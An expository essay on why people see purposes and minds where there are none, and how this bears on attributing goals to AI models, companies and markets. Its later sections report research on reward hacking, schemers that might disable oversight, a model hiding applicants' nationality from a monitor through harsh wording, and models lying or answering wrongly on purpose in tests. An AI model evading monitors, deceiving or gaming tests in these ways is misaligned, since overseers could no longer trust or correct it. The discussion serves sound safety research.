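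Kelemen's questions had mentioned animals that lived near the rocks, which might have encouraged these answers. To check, she tested 23 more children in Boston without mentioning the animals, and they chose purposes for non-living things just as often. She also told about half of them that a scientist would reject the idea that clouds have fluffy parts to help them float. These children chose purposes 77% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest, but the groups were so small that the difference may have been due to chance.

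Kelemen thinks children understand early that people make things for reasons, and that when they don't know a physical explanation, they treat natural objects as if somebody had made them too. If so, children should stop doing this for rocks as they learn some science. That fits the sharp drop among American ten-year-olds but not the British results, where ten-year-olds still chose explanations based on purpose more than half the time.

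### Adults in a hurry

If education only teaches people to suppress the habit of seeing purpose where there is none, the habit should return when they have little time to think. Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset (2009) asked undergraduates to judge explanations and gave some students only a few seconds for each. The hurried students accepted more unwarranted explanations based on purpose than the others did, but made no more mistakes on the control explanations.

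Kelemen, Joshua Rottman and Rebecca Seston gave 80 physical scientists from leading American universities a similar test in *Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (2013). Scientists who had to answer quickly accepted about 29% of the unwarranted purpose statements, while those who could take their time accepted about 15%. Both groups judged the control statements accurately. Humanities scholars did about as well as the scientists, so long education in general probably explains why the scientists accepted fewer unwarranted statements than undergraduates did. Even the hurried scientists rejected about seven in ten of these statements, which shows that the habit can often be resisted.

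The effect of time pressure has since appeared in other samples. Davenport and Coley (2025), in *Means to an end*, tested 157 American undergraduates as part of a study of moral judgement. Students who had to answer within two seconds accepted an average of 5.86 of the nine unwarranted purpose statements, while those who had to wait ten seconds before answering accepted 4.52. The comparison used only these nine statements, so we can't tell from it whether hurried students were also more likely to answer "true" to anything.

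Rottman, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, did make that check with 105 students in Beijing. One control statement, "People chew food in order to strengthen their jaw muscles", had the same form as the test statements but concerned people. Time pressure increased mistakes on the control statements by 6% and acceptance of unwarranted purposes in nature by 14%, a modest difference that only just reached statistical significance. Rottman and colleagues also mention an unpublished experiment of their own that failed to find the effect. Together, the studies make it likely that time pressure increases the acceptance of purposes, but not by much.

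Davenport and Coley had some students read a short text about teleological explanations and where they are appropriate, expecting it to make them think more in terms of purpose. Instead, those students accepted fewer unwarranted statements than students who read something else (4.66 against 5.55). Telling people about the mistake may therefore help them avoid it.

### What people mean when they accept a purpose

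One statement in these experiments is "Earthworms tunnel underground in order to aerate the soil". Researchers count it as false because worms don't tunnel for the sake of the soil. But worms do aerate the soil, and plants benefit. ojalehto, Waxman and Medin, in *Teleological reasoning about nature* (2013), argue that people who accept such statements may be thinking about how living things depend on one another (from a bird's point of view, for example, a tree is for nesting in) and need not believe that anyone designed the worms.

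They point out that this would solve two puzzles. First, infants can tell animals from manufactured objects, so it would be odd for schoolchildren to confuse them. Second, people with little Western schooling accept many purpose statements, even in communities that know a lot about their local plants and animals. For example, Menominee people in Wisconsin say that porcupines may kill trees by stripping their bark but help the forest by letting in light. Someone who thinks this way could accept several purposes for the same thing, each from a different point of view.

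The ecological reading fits some statements much better than others. Other researchers have used the statement "Rocks roll downhill in order to come to rest at the bottom", and it is hard to see whose point of view this could express. If people were thinking about ecological relationships, they should accept the statement about earthworms much more often than this one. Researchers could also ask people who accept that the rocks were pointy so that animals could scratch themselves whether the rocks would have been pointy if no animals had lived there. Someone who believes the purpose explains the shape has a reason to say no, while someone who means only that the shape was useful to animals should say yes.

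Rottman and colleagues thought their results counted against the ecological reading. Chinese adults tend to group things by their relationships, such as a monkey with a banana, while Americans tend to group a monkey with a panda. If thinking about relationships led people to accept purpose-based explanations, Chinese students should have accepted more of them than Western students, but they accepted fewer. This is weak evidence, because the comparison relied on earlier Western samples, and people who group a monkey with a banana don't necessarily know how a forest works.

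The Chinese result suggests that culture affects how many purposes people accept. Few of the Chinese students believed in gods, but those who did accepted no more purposes than those who didn't, so religion may not explain the difference. Students who knew more biology and geology accepted fewer purposes.

Some people may accept statements that natural things have a purpose because they believe nature itself is an agent. Roberts, Handley and Polito (2024), in *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic*, cite earlier studies in which people who held this belief, or who readily attributed human mental states to non-human things, accepted more purpose statements. Rottman and colleagues also tried to measure belief in Mother Nature, but dropped both questions about it because the Chinese translations were ambiguous. If this belief explains many of the answers,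 those people are reasoning sensibly from it, and any mistake is in the belief itself.

### Shapes that chase each other

The classic demonstration of agency detection is a short film that Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel made in 1944. A large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with an opening like a door. Heider and Simmel asked viewers to write down what happened, and almost everyone described characters with feelings. In many accounts the large triangle was a bully who chased the other two.

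In *Belief as explanation*, Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025) dispute the common claim that Heider and Simmel's film of moving shapes proves we see minds everywhere. Heider and Simmel animated the shapes to move like agents, and hardly anything moves that way except living things and imitations of them. Later experimenters found that removing some of these motion cues makes the impression of agency disappear. The viewers also did not think the triangles were alive. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, they were describing the scene they thought the experimenters wanted to show.

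This seems right, and treating the shapes as characters is a good way to predict the film. A viewer who thinks the large triangle is chasing the small one will expect the large one to turn when the small one does. But she would be wrong to expect the large triangle to chase a new shape that somebody slid across the screen, because the film can't respond to anything. The film therefore shows how readily people recognise the movements of agents, but it doesn't show that people see such movements where there are none.

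### Cheap false alarms and costly misses

The anthropologist Stewart Guthrie argued in *Faces in the Clouds* (1993) that religion grows out of our habit of seeing human features in the world. He thought it was safer to mistake a boulder for a bear than to make the opposite mistake. The psychologist Justin Barrett developed this into the theory that humans have a hyperactive agency detection device, which evolved to detect agents from very little evidence. On this theory, some of its false alarms have led people to believe in ghosts, spirits and gods.

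The theory relies on a difference in costs. Suppose a person hears a rustle in the bushes and thinks there is a probability *p* that a predator made it. If she runs and nothing is there, she loses *F*. If she stays and a predator is there, she loses *M* more than she would have by running. Running is the better choice when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*

For example, let *F* be 1 and *M* be 200. Running is the better choice whenever *p* is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. If predators cause 10 rustles in every 1,000, someone who always runs loses 990, because 990 of her escapes are unnecessary, while someone who never runs loses 2,000. Always running is better even though it is a mistake 99% of the time. If predators cause only 2 rustles in every 1,000, always running loses 998 and never running loses 400. Each false alarm does little harm, but an animal that has enough of them will starve.

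The inequality can justify running without justifying the belief that a predator is there. Ryan McKay and Charles Efferson (2010) pointed out that an animal can act cautiously without having a false belief. The person in the bushes can think there is only a 1% chance of a predator and still be right to run. Similarly, a smoke alarm that goes off whenever someone makes toast may be set sensibly, and people who hear it don't have to believe the house is on fire. To explain belief in spirits, Barrett therefore has to show that false alarms change what people believe as well as what they do.

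He also has to explain why people would attribute thoughts to the agent they think they have detected. Willard and Russell-Wilks note that working out what someone is thinking takes far more effort than noticing that someone is there. A person who fears a predator should run away without considering whether it is angry with her. Many gods also have no body, so they could not rustle the leaves.

### Looking for the hyperactive detector

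If people have such a detector, they should report agents too often when the evidence is ambiguous, especially if they feel threatened. David Maij and colleagues (2019) tested this in a series of experiments on threatening situations. Willard and Russell-Wilks report that the participants were, if anything, reluctant to detect agents, and tended to assume that none was present when the cues were ambiguous. A laboratory can't reproduce the fear of being alone in a forest at night, so the theory might still hold in real danger. But the experiments count against the idea that people have a general bias towards seeing agents.

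People do see faces in clouds and electrical sockets. According to Willard and Russell-Wilks, the brain corrects this mistake within about a quarter of a second, and seeing a face doesn't lead people to think that the thing is alive. Even small children know that a doll isn't alive. Willard and Russell-Wilks conclude that nearly thirty years of research has produced no good evidence for a hyperactive agency detector. They have a rival theory to promote, but other reviewers had already reached a similar conclusion. A 2024 review by Atkinson defends Barrett's theory, arguing that critics have confused the claim that false alarms first gave people the idea of spirits with the claim that false alarms sustain existing beliefs. The distinction is useful, but both claims depend on people having false alarms, which experimenters have failed to find.

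### Seeing what one expects

Marc Andersen proposed a different explanation in 2017, based on predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and combines the prediction with the input it receives. In this theory, the brain gives sensory input less weight when it is unreliable, for example in fog.

Suppose a walker sees a dark shape that is three times as likely to appear if somebody is there as if nobody is. If she expected a 5% chance of meeting someone, Bayes' rule raises this to about 14%, and she will probably decide that the shape is a bush. If she started at 50%, the probability rises to 75%, and she may see a person. Her expectation would matter much less in bright sunlight. If what she sees then is 50 times as likely when nobody is there as when somebody is, even a 50% expectation falls to about 2%.

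In a preregistered study, Andersen and colleagues (2019) had people look for beings in a virtual forest. Participants who expected many beings reported far more false sightings than those who expected few. Poor visibility also increased false sightings, but much less.

A device that is always hyperactive should produce too many detections whatever people expect. If expectations are responsible instead, people who expect few agents should miss some that are present. Szymanek and colleagues (2024) found the second pattern when they asked people to listen for voices in noise. Participants who expected many voices heard some that weren't there, and those who expected few missed some that were. Overall, participants did not tend to hear too many.

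It is harder to tell whether expectations changed what these people heard or only what they answered. Someone who is unsure about a recording but believes that most of them contain a voice would be sensible to say yes. Experimenters could ask participants to repeat what the voice said, and see whether those who expected voices reported definite words when there was only noise. Paying participants for correct answers would not settle the question, because they would earn more by guessing in line with a reliable expectation.

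In either case, religious belief may cause some of the experiences that Barrett thought produced it. People who have heard since childhood that spirits live in the forest are more likely to think they have noticed one there. This does not explain why people first believed in spirits.

### Using a mind to explain what we can't

Willard and Russell-Wilks think that people invented spirits to explain important events they couldn't otherwise explain. In 1937, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard described the collapse of a granary on some people among the Azande of central Africa. The Azande knew that termites had eaten through the supports, but they also wanted to know why the granary fell at that moment and on those people. They concluded that somebody had used witchcraft, although nobody had seen or heard an agent. Willard and Russell-Wilks think that such inferences take effort and become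 more elaborate over generations.

Adam Waytz and colleagues (2010) found some support for this account when they gave people descriptions of gadgets that worked either predictably or unpredictably. People were more likely to describe the unpredictable ones as if they had minds. Explaining a storm as somebody's anger also gives people something to do about it, because they know how to calm an angry person. None of this shows directly how belief in gods began, since nobody recorded it, but it fits the decline of supernatural explanations of weather and disease where scientific ones have become familiar.

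The gadgets are also a warning to anyone who takes the intentional stance. Roberts and colleagues report that thinking of something as having a mind makes it seem more predictable. In their own survey of 289 British residents during the COVID-19 pandemic, people who readily attributed minds and purposes to non-human things found the pandemic less uncertain and less threatening. But attributing a goal to something can make it feel predictable without helping anyone predict it. For example, one of the survey's statements was that the goal of some viruses is to make people sick. Selection favours variants that infect more people, and whether those variants make people sicker depends on how the illness affects transmission. Someone who relied on the supposed goal would instead expect new variants to cause ever worse illness.

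### Attributing minds to chatbots

People treated computer programs as if they had minds long before modern chatbots. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements into questions. He later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

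People can be polite to a computer without thinking it has feelings. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney (1999) had people work with a computer and then rate its performance. People gave higher ratings when they entered them on the same computer than on a different one, as if to spare its feelings. When the researchers asked, people generally denied that they would ever do this. Nass thought they were applying social habits automatically rather than acting on a belief about the computer.

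More recent surveys have asked about beliefs directly. Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming (2024) asked 300 Americans how capable ChatGPT was of having experiences. About two-thirds thought it had at least a slight capacity for them, and people who used it more often tended to attribute more. In a 2023 survey analysed by Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues, about one in five American adults believed that some existing AI system was sentient. Chatbots have become much more capable since then, so both figures may be out of date. Both surveys also measured beliefs about experience rather than goals. Dennett's chess player could attribute a goal to her computer without thinking that it felt anything, and someone might think a chatbot had feelings without being able to say what it was trying to achieve.

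People have far better reasons to suspect a mind in a chatbot than in a rock. Chatbots learn from text that people wrote, and companies train them to hold pleasant conversations. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) measured how often leading models behaved in human-like ways, for example by expressing empathy or using the word "I". Most of these behaviours first appeared only after several exchanges. In an experiment with 1,101 people, the researchers confirmed that such behaviour predicts how human-like a chatbot seems to users. A user who senses a mind behind the words may therefore be reacting, much as Heider and Simmel's viewers did, to cues that come from people.

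We can still ask whether attributing a particular goal to the chatbot helps predict what it will do. Suppose it apologises after a user complains about an error. If it apologised because it wants to give correct answers, it should defend a correct answer when the user complains about it. If it is producing the kind of reply that usually follows a complaint, it should apologise for the correct answer too. A user who has only complained about real errors can't tell which explanation is right, even if the apologies sound sincere.

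### From common mistakes to a debunking argument

A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people would hold it even if it were false. Someone might use these findings against nearly any claim that a mindless system has a goal, and critics have made a similar charge against AI researchers who attribute goals to their models. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. People often see goals and purposes in things that have none.
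2. The tendency behind those mistakes also makes people see a goal in some other system, such as natural selection, a market or a computer program.
3. It would do so whether or not the system had the goal.
4. So the fact that the goal seems obvious is little evidence that the system has it.
5. So we should reject the attribution.

The evidence for the first premise is uneven. There is good evidence that young children explain rocks and ponds in terms of purpose, and reasonably good evidence that adults do so when hurried. The evidence for a hyperactive agent detector is poor, and people who don't expect an agent sometimes miss one. An argument based on a general human instinct for seeing agents everywhere therefore rests on the weakest part of the research.

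The second premise needs separate support for each system. People who accept that rocks are pointy so that animals can scratch themselves are mistaken about why rocks have that shape, but they needn't think that a rock will do anything to achieve a goal. A trader who says that a market wants lower interest rates is talking about how the market will behave, and may have picked up the phrase from other traders without being generally prone to seeing purposes. We also use our ability to recognise goals to understand other people, and it often works well there, so using it doesn't by itself make an attribution suspect.

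The third premise is a matter of degree. In Kelemen's results, it is nearly true of the Boston children and clearly false of the American adults. The adults accepted purposes that benefited the thing itself for 67% of the animals' features and 9% of the features of non-living things. If we count only the animals' features as really having purposes, an adult's acceptance is about seven times as likely when there is a purpose as when there isn't, so it would raise a 50% probability of a purpose to about 88%. The children accepted 75% and 74%, so their acceptance would barely change the 50%.

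These rates apply only to the features in Kelemen's pictures. Nobody has worked out comparable rates for markets or computer programs, because that would require an agreed list of which ones have goals. When we don't know how often people's intuitions are wrong, we can reasonably give those intuitions less weight at first, especially if the observer is in a hurry, doesn't know how the system works, or has been told to expect an agent.

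An unreliable way of forming beliefs can still produce a true one, so people's readiness to see purpose doesn't show that a particular attribution of purpose is wrong. An attribution is warranted if it predicts better than its rivals, however people came to believe it. For example, even if people are too quick to see purposes in insects, that would have given Seeley and Buhrman no reason to expect their honeybee swarms to choose differently.

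Lower initial trust matters most when there is little other evidence. Suppose an observer starts at 20 to 1 against a goal, instead of at even odds, because of the research on children and hurried adults. If her only evidence is that the system looks purposeful, and she thinks this impression is twice as common when there is a goal, she should still put the odds at 10 to 1 against. A good experiment could overcome those odds, as in the example of the moving food.

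The research is another reason for her to be careful, because her expectations could affect the experiment. She might count an ambiguous movement as a success, or compare the goal with a weak alternative description. To guard against this, she can have someone who doesn't know what the goal predicts record the results, and ask someone who doubts the system has that goal to choose the alternative.

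## Arguments about AI that treat training as a designer

To train an AI model, a program scores the model's output, calculates how small changes to the model's numerical weights would affect the score, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that raises the score. It repeats this many times. In reinforcement learning, a common kind of training, the score is called the reward. Training is a mindless designer, like natural selection, and writers on AI safety often argue from this similarity. Some describe what evolution or training "wanted", but this strengthens an argument only if it helps us predict what a trained model will do.

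### The contraception argument

Natural selection favoured people who left descendants, yet many people use contraception to avoid having children. The argument from this fact to AI runs roughly as follows:

1. Evolution "wanted" people to leave as many descendants as possible.
2. It produced people who want other things, such as sex, food and company.
3. Pursuing those things used to lead to descendants, but with contraception it often doesn't.
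4. Training similarly "wants" models to get a high reward.
5. So training may produce models that want something else, and that behave badly when circumstances change.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave an influential version in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, although their example was the decision not to have children. They distinguished what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for. A bottle cap holds water because its designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching. They counted a system as an optimiser only if it searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents. They called an optimiser produced by training a mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one used in training.

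An agent could get a reward for reaching the door of a maze, where every door in training is red. It may learn to go to doors or to red things. Its behavior won't show which until it enters a maze with a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

In this argument, giving evolution a goal doesn't help us predict what people will do. If we expected them to do what evolution "wanted", we would expect them to refuse contraception. To predict that they will use it, we need to know what people want and how contraception lets them get it without having children. Likewise, in the maze, if we assume that training "wanted" the agent to reach doors, we would predict that it will go to the blue door, but the agent's rewards fit a liking for red things equally well.

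Lauro Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022 that they had trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Knowing that the coin never moved during training helps predict this behavior.

Hubinger and colleagues described evolution as only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. Evolution shows that selecting for one thing can produce agents that want another, but it doesn't show how often this will happen in AI.

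### Whether reward is something a model wants

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner disputed the common assumption that very capable models would pursue reward itself. He argued that reward changes a model's habits, and that the model need not want reward or even represent it. He called an agent a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. In his example, the task is eating pizza, and an agent that would rather have the pizza than the reward isn't a reward optimiser, however much reward it has collected.

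*Two notions of a goal* draws the distinction more generally. A goal can be a state that an agent acts to bring about, or a measure of success that a learning process uses to change the agent. Reward is a goal in the second sense during training, but the trained model may or may not have it as a goal in the first sense.

Turner's reply is a good objection to the view that models must want reward by definition, but it doesn't show that no model will want it. He later restricted his claim to methods that adjust a model's behaviour directly, without having it plan using a learned model of its surroundings. His definition also concerns what an agent chooses, so researchers can test for reward-seeking by offering a model a way to get the reward without doing the task.

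### Whether human evolution is a good comparison

Quintin Pope wrote *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) about a sudden jump in AI abilities that safety methods fail to keep up with, but he also discussed why people don't pursue genetic fitness. Evolution changes the genome once per generation, while each brain learns throughout its life. Pope calculated that a brain updating twice a second makes about 1.2 billion updates in twenty years. A man who uses condoms learned his desires in the modern environment, not the ancestral one. Pope therefore compared ancestral and modern people to two separate training runs, not to one model that meets new conditions after its training.

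In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope pointed to another difference between evolution and AI training. Evolution couldn't discourage a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream. Developers can penalise a model for bad behaviour, and its training data also contains a lot of information about what people value.

In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, Zvi Mowshowitz complained that Pope's standard would rule out almost any argument from past cases, since AI seldom shares their exact mechanism. A reply to Mowshowitz's response defended Pope's example of a car company run by insane clowns who use landmines as hubcaps. Other car makers can learn nothing from that company's explosions, because the causes are so different.

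Evolution and training are somewhat more alike than Pope suggests. Neither selects between two dispositions that have produced the same results so far, which was enough to make the agent run past the coin. But Pope is right that developers can correct a bad disposition if they notice it, and that a language model has read about human values, whereas our ancestors had no concept of inclusive fitness. We can therefore learn more about how often models go wrong from experiments on them than from human evolution.

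### Expecting an optimiser to choose what we would

Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a different lesson from biology in *Anthropomorphic Optimism* (2008), which discusses the biologists who had expected animals to limit their breeding for the good of the group. He thought they had used their own brains to guess what evolution would do. Someone who wonders how her tribe could survive a food shortage may think of limiting each couple to one child, but not of having as many children as possible and eating other people's. Human brains don't generate solutions that people would rank so low, but evolution has no such ranking. Yudkowsky thought the biologists had started from a solution they liked and then found reasons why selection would favour it.

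In *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, Yudkowsky cites an experiment in which Wade bred flour beetles from the smallest populations, and the adults came to eat eggs and larvae. Cannibalism wasn't the only thing that changed, so Yudkowsky's account is a little too simple. Still, the experiment shows that someone who selects for a result may get it by a method she never considered. Similarly, a coding model rewarded when its program passes tests may learn to alter the tests.

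Yudkowsky also made his point without giving evolution any preferences, by saying that genes for cannibalism would spread faster than genes for restraint. The prediction is the same. To apply this version to training, we should list the ways a model could raise its score, including those we would consider stupid or repellent, and ask which the model is most likely to find.

The warning also applies to pessimists about AI. Someone who expects a model to seize power because she would do so in its place is using her own preferences to predict the model's behaviour.

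Knowing how people behave may help more in predicting language models than in predicting evolution. Anthropic's *Persona selection model* (2026) starts from the fact that these models first learn to predict text, much of it by or about people. On this account, a model can simulate a vast range of characters, and the assistant that users talk to is one of them. Anthropic notes that its assistants often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, although nobody explicitly trained them to. If the account is right, asking what a certain sort of person would do should often help predict what the model will do. It should help less with behaviour that later training produced because it scored well.

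### Which dispositions survive training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a more careful kind of selection reasoning in December 2025, which they called the behavioral selection model. They asked which patterns of thought would lead a model to act in ways that cause training to keep those patterns. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds of pattern that could do equally well:

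| Pattern | What it pursues | In training | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or influence over the released model, for its own sake | Gets the highest score it can | Looks for new ways to get reward or keep its influence |
| Schemer | A long-term goal that it can pursue better after release | Gets the highest score it can | May disable oversight or try to gain power |
| Kludge | Many narrow aims, such as flattering users or passing known tests | Gets the highest score it can | Keeps its old habits and is unlikely to try very new strategies |

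The reasoning doesn't require training to want anything. It also shows that we can learn little about a model's motives from its scores. By Bayes' rule, if all three patterns of motivation make the observed behaviour equally likely, their relative odds don't change, however long the training lasts.

We need other assumptions to choose between the patterns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) suggests that training may favour simple goals that apply everywhere, which both fitness-seekers and schemers have. But a schemer also has to keep checking whether a high score still serves its long-term goal. If the answer is always yes during training, this extra reasoning is never useful and may disappear. That is plausible, but we can't say how likely it is without knowing how training affects unused reasoning in real models.

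Changing the circumstances is more informative. Developers could honestly offer a model control over its own reward on an isolated computer. A model that cares only about its current reward should set it to the maximum, while a schemer should refuse so that the developers will still release it. Developers could also ask the model to monitor another copy of itself. A schemer might cover up the copy's misbehaviour, but a reward-seeker that expects a reward for reporting misbehaviour has little reason to. Redwood Research warns that a model may not believe the offer is honest, and that developers who train against such tests may only teach it to hide its motives.

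The follow-up acknowledges a large gap in the approach, which leaves out how a model's motives might change as the model reflects on them. According to the follow-up, this process could be the main influence on what AI systems want.

### A rationale the model doesn't have

Selection reasoning can explain why a disposition survived training without showing that the model represents the reason. Suppose a chatbot flatters its users because people gave flattering answers higher ratings. Those ratings are the rationale for the flattery, but the chatbot may not represent them.

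Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss a harder case from an experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues. A model summarised loan applications, and a second copy used the summaries to decide on the applications. The researchers deliberately rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants of other nationalities more critically, which let the second copy identify them without alerting the monitor.

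The clear rationale for the wording is that it gets information past the monitor. The model may have planned this, or it may only have a reflex to write harshly about certain people. To test this, an experimenter could tell the model that the monitor is off. A model with a plan might go back to stating the nationality, while one with a reflex should keep writing harshly. A bird that understands its broken-wing display differs in the same way from one that would perform it for a predator looking the other way. Smith and colleagues expect the model has only a reflex, because its training was so narrow, but they say nobody can be sure without further tests.

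### What language models believe and want

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind take Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps predict what the system does. They note that we can often infer a system's beliefs, desires or actions if we know the other two. We can usually guess what an animal wants, such as food or safety, but we may know neither the beliefs nor the desires of a language model. If a model gives a wrong answer in biology, we can't tell from the answer alone whether it wants to help but is mistaken, or knows the right answer and wants to mislead.

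A model's apparent beliefs also change easily with the prompt. Smith and colleagues studied an honesty test in which a model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a site beneath the White House, and the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When asked who would write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. If the researchers told Gemini to stop role-playing, it nearly always went back to calling itself Gemini. But when they told it that it was Qwen, a rival model, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. Both prompts led Gemini to contradict what it says elsewhere, but it may have believed that it was Qwen.

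In another test, a user claimed that the right answer would help him build a biological weapon and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model, often gave a wrong letter and then explained that the error was deliberate. If its goal had been to deceive him, it would not have disclosed the error, unless it was bad at deception.

Smith and colleagues conclude that beliefs and goals are hard to attribute to language models and may even be underdetermined. The problem is most serious in conversation, where the only evidence is what the model has said. A model that edits files or runs programs provides more evidence, because its actions may contradict its words. Some uncertainty would be harmless. Someone who believes she left her keycard at home may have no definite belief about whether it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, but we can still predict that she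 will look for it at home.

*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* argues that the intentional stance is the best way to explain large language models, because their output is often indistinguishable from a person's. A commenter points out that the word "wants" leads us to expect different things of a thermostat than of a person. Saying that a language model wants something therefore predicts little until we know which of those expectations apply to it. This seems right, and producing similar output to a person's isn't enough to show which ones apply.

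Philosophers disagree about whether successful prediction is enough for real agency. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) thinks we should ask whether we have good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an agent. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that a language model's words, like a thermometer's reading, are about things only because people interpret them that way, so the model can't be morally responsible for them. Keshet could be right about responsibility even if attributing a goal to the model predicts its behaviour very well, just as a chess player can predict a computer's moves without blaming it for them.

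### Talking apes and scheming machines

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, criticises research on whether AI models scheme and compares it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe reportedly signed "water" and "bird" on seeing a swan. This looked like a new word, but she may have been naming the water and the bird separately. Herbert Terrace later studied recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of his signs repeated what his teachers had just signed.

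Summerfield and colleagues thought that scheming research was making similar mistakes. It relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked control conditions and a clear theory, and described models in terms that assumed human-like motives. Suppose an experimenter tells a model to achieve its goal at all costs, and the model switches off a program that monitors it. To find out whether the instruction prompted this, she also needs to run the experiment without the instruction.

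The comparison is a good argument for better experiments, but it isn't evidence that models can't scheme. A control condition could just as well strengthen the case that they do. Researchers also have an advantage they didn't have with Nim, because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one sentence of its instructions each time.

### Systematic and incoherent errors

If a model pursues the wrong goal, we might expect its failures to point in the same direction. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured whether they do. They gave models the same task many times and divided the error into bias, which is how far the average result is from the right one, and variance, which is how much the results differ from one another. In the simplest version,

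incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 100. A model that always outputs 110 has a squared bias of 100 and no variance, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 90 half the time and 110 the other half is also always off by 10, but it has no bias and a variance of 100, so its incoherence is 1.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their failures became. The effect of size varied between experiments, but in several, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

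The results are evidence against explaining most of these errors by a single hidden goal. They are weaker evidence about rare sabotage. Suppose a model sabotages a task at random in 2% of runs and does it perfectly in the rest. If we score sabotage as 1 and success as 0, the squared bias is 0.02² = 0.0004 and the variance is 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The incoherence is then 98%, even if every act of sabotage serves the same goal. Low incoherence doesn't show that a model has a goal either, since a model that has learned a wrong date will give it every time.

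### Harm without a plan

A strategy can be dangerous whether or not the model represents it. An applicant who loses a loan because of a harsh summary is no better off if the model wrote it by reflex. Smith and colleagues accept that simple forms of deception can do serious harm. They focus on planned deception because developers can usually use ordinary tests to measure and correct a habit such as flattery, while a model with a plan might work around those tests.

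This difference matters if the monitor is repaired so that it penalises harsh wording as well. A model that plans to get information past the monitor may switch at once to another signal, such as the order in which it lists an applicant's debts, while a model with only a reflex has no other signal ready. But if developers keep training the second model against the monitor, training will strengthen any other wording that happens to get through. That model could then evade one monitor after another without planning to, so developers need a separate check that is not used in training.

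## Arguments about AI that give goals to companies, markets and populations of agents

Developers decide how to train a model, but they face pressure from rivals, customers and investors. Some writers attribute goals to companies and markets too, or to the large groups of AI agents that companies now run together.

### Companies as slow AIs

In 2017 Elon Musk described an AI whose job is to pick strawberries and which ends up covering the planet with strawberry fields. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, published that year, replied that machines like this already surround us and that we call them corporations. Another novelist, Charles Stross, in *Dude, you broke the Future!*, a talk given the same month that Chiang's essay was circulating among technologists, made a similar claim. Boing Boing (2017) summarised it as the view that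 corporations are "slow AIs". The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A large company pursues growth or profit.
2. Competition rewards it for ignoring other things that people value.
3. It can do far more than any one person.
4. Outsiders find it hard to control.
5. So large companies are already superhuman agents with the wrong goals.

Chiang's example of the first premise was Facebook, which had no paid version without ads. He said this was because its goal was to show people ads. In November 2023 its parent company, Meta, began selling ad-free subscriptions in Europe, where regulators had restricted its use of personal data. A goal of showing ads would have led us to expect Meta not to sell them. The goal of making a profit explains the decision better, because the subscription gave Meta a legal argument for continuing to target ads at everyone who didn't pay.

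A company's managers compare the revenue from different options, so it isn't surprising that attributing a goal to the company sometimes predicts what it does. To find out whether the goal belongs to the company or to the person running it, we could check whether a successor with different tastes makes the same choices. If so, the company's goal predicts those choices better than the leader's tastes do. We can't test Meta this way yet, because Mark Zuckerberg has run it from the start and controls most of the votes.

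Chiang conceded that corporations don't operate autonomously. The people in charge can ask whether a plan is a good idea, though he thought capitalism discourages this. Employees can also refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. The second premise therefore describes a tendency, and its strength varies with how much competition a company faces and who works there.

Chiang also concluded that technologists who fear superintelligent AI have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Stross agreed that they were projecting, but according to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* he also wanted people to use the history of corporations as a template for thinking about AI. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). He accepted that companies and future AIs might both pursue a target while ignoring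 most of what people care about. But he wrote that concluding from this that fears of AI are absurd is like noticing that fusion power plants would resemble stars and concluding that nobody will ever build such a plant. Several of his readers objected that Chiang was really writing about capitalism. He mostly was, but he also said that the fears don't reflect a real threat, and the resemblance between companies and AI doesn't support that claim.

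### Moloch

Alexander's earlier *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), named after a god to whom people in the Bible sacrifice children, describes situations in which competition leads everyone to give up something they all value. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Moloch Hasn't Won*, counts fourteen of these situations and describes them as bad equilibria. In an equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour.

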